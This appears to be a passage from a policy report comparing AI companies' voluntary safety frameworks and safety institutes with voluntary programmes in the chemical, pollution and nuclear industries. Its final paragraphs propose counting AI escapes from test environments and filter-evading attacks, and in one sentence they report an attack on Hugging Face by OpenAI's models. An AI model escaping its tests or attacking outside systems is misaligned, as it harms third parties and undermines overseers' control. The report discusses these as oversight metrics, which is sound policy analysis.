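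Critics of stronger powers also fear political control. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in February 2026 and was in a legal dispute with the company over a contract. Just Security points out that nobody has explained why the June order singled out Anthropic's models, which supports Londoño's worry about official discretion. But the officials involved were using powers they already had, and politics also affected the voluntary British institute when the White House cut off its access, so denying an institute stronger powers does not prevent political interference in AI testing. A statute could at least require published criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal, none of which Anthropic is known to have had in June.

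On 30 November, the British institute published a letter from its directors to the prime minister, Andy Burnham (de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). The directors warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof the methods will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The institute could give this warning without legal powers, but having such powers would not remove the scientific uncertainty. An official who could block a release would still have to decide whether a company must prove that its model is safe or the government must prove that it is dangerous.

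## Evidence from voluntary programmes in other industries

Only twelve companies have frontier safety frameworks, the oldest framework is three years old, and nobody regularly counts the harms that the frameworks are meant to prevent. Researchers who study pollution have much better data. Since 1987, American factories above a certain size have had to report their releases of toxic chemicals to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) every year, whether or not they belong to a voluntary programme. Researchers can therefore compare thousands of members and non-members over many years.

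### Who joins

The main difficulty is selection bias, the error that arises when firms that join a programme already differ from the others in ways that affect the result. In an invented example, an industry has 50 well-run firms that cut their pollution by 8% a year and 50 badly run firms that cut theirs by 2%. If the well-run firms are more likely to join a voluntary programme, its members will cut pollution faster on average than non-members, even if the programme has no effect.

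| | Well-run firms | Badly run firms | Average yearly cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 40 | 10 | 6.8% |
| Non-members | 10 | 40 | 3.2% |

Members seem to cut their pollution more than twice as fast as non-members, although the programme has no effect. If the badly run firms had been keener to join, the same programme would have looked harmful. Comparing well-run members only with well-run non-members would solve the problem, but researchers usually can't see which firms are well run.

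The same difficulty applies to AI companies. Those that already employed safety staff had the most reason to publish a framework, so they would probably look more careful than the rest even if no framework had ever changed a decision.

### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry's trade association created Responsible Care in 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Every member had to adopt the programme's six codes, which contained over 100 management practices but set no pollution targets. Companies chose their own goals and assessed their own progress. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for failing to comply.

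In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox studied 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and estimated how much a facility of a given size and type would normally release. They scored each firm on how far its facilities were above or below that level, and compared how quickly members and non-members improved.

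Members started out polluting more than similar firms and improved more slowly. When King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between firms, the difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant, so the safer conclusion is that members improved no faster than non-members. That test was also weak because it relied on the few firms that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their releases more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier. Over the same years, the industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted releases by nearly half. A member could therefore have truthfully advertised large reductions since joining even if the programme had contributed nothing to them.

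*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) dealt with selection more directly, by looking for reasons to join that were unrelated to the pollution of the plant being studied. For example, a company might join Responsible Care because local officials pressed it to clean up its plant in New Jersey. Its plant in Louisiana would then become a member too, for reasons unrelated to its own releases. The method fails if the pressure in New Jersey also affects the Louisiana plant's releases in other ways, perhaps because the company installs the same new equipment at both plants.

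Using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger estimated that membership in Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Their earlier draft, which used a smaller sample, mostly found no difference, so the size of the harm is uncertain. But neither version found that the programme reduced pollution on average.

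The same researchers reached a different result for safety. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran examined 304 accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital. Members' plants had 1.59 of these accidents a year per 100 plants, compared with 1.12 at other plants. But after correcting for selection into membership, they estimated that membership had prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69%.

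That estimate is shaky. It is statistically significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than researchers usually accept. It also implies that without the programme, members' plants would have had 4.3 accidents a year per 100, almost four times the rate at other plants. Matching members' plants with similar non-members' plants gave an estimated reduction of only 0.66.

If the programme did improve safety, their explanation for the difference is convincing. An accident exposes a company to lawsuits and higher insurance costs, and managers can prevent many accidents cheaply by paying attention. Responsible Care also made chief executives sign annual reports and answer to their peers, which probably helped. Cutting pollution required expensive equipment and often brought the company no profit. The simple economic model of promises predicts the same pattern, which also fits the record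 of the AI institutes, whose best-documented successes involved flaws that companies had their own reasons to fix.

### The disputed 33/50 programme

In 1991 the EPA asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. About 1,300 agreed. The EPA rewarded them with publicity and certificates, and they faced no penalty for leaving or missing the goals. The EPA announced that the companies had met the final goal a year early.

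But the EPA measured progress from 1988, three years before the programme began. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of EPA Voluntary Programs* (Brouhle, Griffiths and Wolverton, 2007) cites a government audit which found that 40% of the reductions the EPA counted had happened before the programme existed and 25% came from companies that never joined.

After modelling chemical firms' decisions to join, Khanna and Damon (1999) found in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program* that participation significantly reduced toxic releases between 1991 and 1993. Participation also lowered firms' current return on investment but raised their expected long-run profits. The short-term loss is some evidence that the programme had practical force.

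Vidovic and Khanna (2007), in *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises?*, disagreed. They studied firms from 19 industry groups that the EPA had invited to join, followed them to 1995, and attributed the decline to a trend independent of the programme. The programme may have worked among chemical firms and failed elsewhere, or the earlier study may have credited it with reductions that would have happened anyway.

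Studies with better data still disagreed. *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?* (Vidovic and Khanna, 2011) compared 2,034 facilities whose parent companies had all joined the programme. Facilities that had made their own commitment did no better than the rest. This comparison would miss any benefit that a company's pledge brought to all its facilities equally. *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program* (Bi and Khanna, 2012) also included facilities of companies that had stayed out, and found that participants cut their releases faster.

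*Is there Life after Death?* (Hoang, McGuire and Prakash, 2016) gives the largest estimate. It followed about 20,000 facilities and found that participation cut toxicity-weighted releases by as much as 66% during the programme and by a further 20–30% after it ended. That is hard to reconcile with the EPA figures it also reports, in which participants cut their releases by 51% and other companies by 38%. For every 100 tonnes at the start, participants had 49 left, only about 21% less than the 62 they would have had at the other companies' rate. Weighting by toxicity could explain some of the gap between 21% and 66%, but the result must also depend heavily on the statistical model.

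The 33/50 programme had exact targets, compulsory reporting and over a thousand participants, yet researchers were still arguing 25 years later about whether it had had any effect. Claims about how much the AI frameworks have achieved rest on far less evidence. A 2007 review of several voluntary programmes, published in Resources, the magazine of a Washington think tank, concluded that truly convincing evidence of dramatic improvements was lacking. The reviewers found it hard to recommend such programmes where the public wants major changes in behaviour.

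### Whether certification helps

A common proposal for AI is to have outsiders check that companies keep their promises. Nicole Darnall and Stephen Sides tested this idea in 2008 by pooling nine earlier studies, which covered more than 30,000 firms. EPOnline's *Study* (2008) reports that firms outside voluntary programmes performed 7.7% better than participants, and 24% better than firms in programmes that let participants monitor themselves. Darnall blamed the lack of outside monitoring, which allows some companies to take credit without doing the work.

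The result is suggestive, but pooling studies does not remove their selection bias. Programmes that require certification may also attract different firms from those without this requirement. ISO 14001, an international standard for managing a company's effects on the environment, requires a certificate from an outside auditor. Michael Toffel's *Resolving Information Asymmetries in Markets* used data on thousands of American factories and found that the standard attracted cleaner firms, which improved further after adopting it. Potoski and Prakash's *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* analysed about 3,700 American facilities and found that adopting the standard improved their compliance with government regulations.

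Responsible Care later provided a better test, because it made certification compulsory in 2005 and researchers could compare the programme before and after. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities, though serious accidents are so rare that the study could have missed a modest benefit.

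One likely reason is that the certifiers examined a company's management system, so it could pass by having the right procedures, however much it polluted. The auditors that AI companies have promised to hire under the 2026 White House accord could have the same problem.

The evidence on certification in other fields is thin. *The Evidence Base for Environmental and Socioeconomic Impacts of "Sustainable" Certification* identified 37 relevant studies of labels for sustainably produced goods and services. Only 14 used methods likely to give credible results, and six of those found benefits. Flankova, Tashman and colleagues (2024) point out in *When Are Voluntary Environmental Programs More Effective?* that most research has looked at one programme at a time, which makes it hard to tell which features matter.

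### When a regulator is watching

Brouhle and colleagues chose to study a voluntary programme for metal finishers, partly because those firms faced a credible threat of regulation. In 1995 the EPA had proposed strict new limits on the industry's waste water. Three years later the agency and the industry's trade associations launched the programme with seven goals, most of them numerical, such as halving water use. By 2002, 550 facilities had joined.

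A study of a voluntary programme for metal finishers found no robust evidence that joining reduced a facility's toxic air emissions. Facilities under a greater threat of regulation tended to cut their emissions more, whether or not they had joined. This correlation suggests that the prospect of regulation did more than membership, although the study's measure of the threat may have picked up other pressures. In 2003 the EPA exempted metal finishers from the final rule, which the industry's association called "the achievement of a generation". The voluntary programme may have helped to win that exemption, as models of regulatory threat would predict, but the timing alone does not prove it.

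Jodi Short and Michael Toffel examined which firms keep a promise to police themselves in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), a study of American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Facilities were more likely to keep the promise when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and when they had made it without an explicit threat of punishment. Facilities with a poor record of obeying the law were less likely to keep it. Inspectors don't choose their targets at random, so differences between the facilities could explain some of the apparent effect of close supervision.

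Short and Toffel's result, taken literally, favours steady inspection over occasional threats. American AI policy in 2026 has been closer to the opposite. The government routinely tests models only with developers' consent, but in June officials abruptly took two of Anthropic's models off the market.

A regulator that relies on consent can also see a danger and fail to act. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission set up a scheme in which the five largest independent investment banks volunteered to have their whole business supervised. One of them, Bear Stearns, collapsed in March 2008, and the Federal Reserve lent about $29 billion to arrange its sale. The commission's inspector general found that staff had noticed the bank's heavy exposure to mortgage securities but had not made it reduce the risk. The commission's chairman ended the scheme that September and said that "voluntary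 regulation does not work". That was too sweeping, because banks under compulsory supervision failed in the same crisis. Still, the inspector general's finding is a warning for AI safety institutes, which can also identify a problem without being able to make a company fix it.

### The nuclear operators' institute

The best-known success is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). American electricity companies founded it in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Joseph Rees, a political scientist, called his 1994 book about it *Hostages of Each Other* because the companies believed that another accident at any plant could end the whole industry.

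About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes experienced staff from other companies' plants, who know what good practice looks like and where a plant might hide its problems. The team watches people at work, compares what it sees with INPO's standards, and rates the plant. INPO keeps the ratings from the public but discloses them to the assembled chief executives at an annual meeting, so the head of a badly run plant has to face peers whose businesses depend on that plant's safety.

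The nuclear companies also own a mutual insurer, which requires its members to belong to INPO and considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums. Federal law gives the companies a further stake in one another's conduct, because every operator has to contribute if an accident costs more than the first layer of insurance covers. The maximum contribution is more than $150 million for each reactor an operator has.

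INPO has no power to close a plant, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does. INPO normally keeps its findings confidential so that staff will speak openly to its inspectors. But King and Lenox report that INPO had twice shown its assessment of a plant to the commission, which carried out its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown. A company that ignored INPO therefore risked having its plant shut down by the commission.

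Rees concluded that INPO had greatly reduced the risk of accidents. American plants did become more reliable in the 1980s, with far fewer emergency shutdowns, and INPO's mechanism is more convincing than anything in Responsible Care. But researchers cannot measure INPO's effect as they measured Responsible Care's, because every American operator joined at the start, leaving no non-members to compare, and the commission tightened its own rules in the same years. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that this problem is typical of programmes in concentrated industries. INPO also missed serious damage at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, as did the commission. In 2002, workers there found that acid had eaten most of the way through the reactor's steel lid.

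Andrew King's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, describes three features that effective programmes share. They use outside pressure, from campaigners or the threat of regulation, to discipline their members. They evaluate compliance clearly and impartially, often through third parties, and they have forums where members can negotiate new rules. INPO has all three, while Responsible Care in its first decade had little beyond the forums.

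### What carries over to AI

The small number of leading AI companies should make something like INPO easier to organise. A dozen companies could inspect one another more readily than 1,500 chemical firms could, and their engineers would understand what they saw. But electricity companies in the 1980s mostly had regional monopolies and could pass their costs on to customers, so they lost nothing by helping one another run their plants more safely. AI companies compete for the same customers and staff, and an inspector from a rival might learn how to build a better model. The companies would probably have to use independent inspectors, who could keep secrets but might know less.

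AI companies also have less reason to fear one another's accidents. When the government suspended Anthropic's models in June 2026, the other companies kept selling theirs and may have gained customers. American law requires nuclear operators to share the cost of one another's disasters, but no such law covers AI developers. A catastrophe could still hurt every AI company by turning the public against the industry, but a company can't be sure of that when it decides whether to spend money on inspecting a competitor. Lawmakers could make developers share the risk by requiring them to contribute to a common fund for large losses. Such a fund would work only if someone could rate each company's risk well enough to set fair contributions.

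The speed of AI development is a more serious obstacle. A reactor runs for decades, so an inspection every two years can track its condition, and lessons from one plant remain useful at another. AI companies release new models every few months, and a rating could be out of date before the chief executives next met. Inspectors would have to review each company's methods and monitoring continuously, and examine each important model before the company used it widely.

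Safety frameworks are hard to evaluate because the harms they are meant to prevent are rare and severe. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of twelve companies has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year. The chance of five years passing without one would be 55%. If safety frameworks halved each company's risk, that chance would rise to 74%. Someone who first thought it equally likely that the frameworks halved the risk or did nothing should, after five years without a catastrophe, be only 57% confident that they work.

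The nuclear industry deals with this by counting smaller events that can lead to accidents, such as emergency shutdowns and failures of safety equipment. AI companies could count escapes from test environments, attacks that get past a model's filters, and dangerous abilities that they discover only after release. These counts would be comparable only if every developer had to report them in the same way, whether or not it had a framework. Vidovic and Khanna relied on compulsory pollution reports because other researchers had found that companies' voluntary reports of greenhouse gas cuts were biased. California's reporting law is a start, but its threshold is so high that it did not cover the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models.
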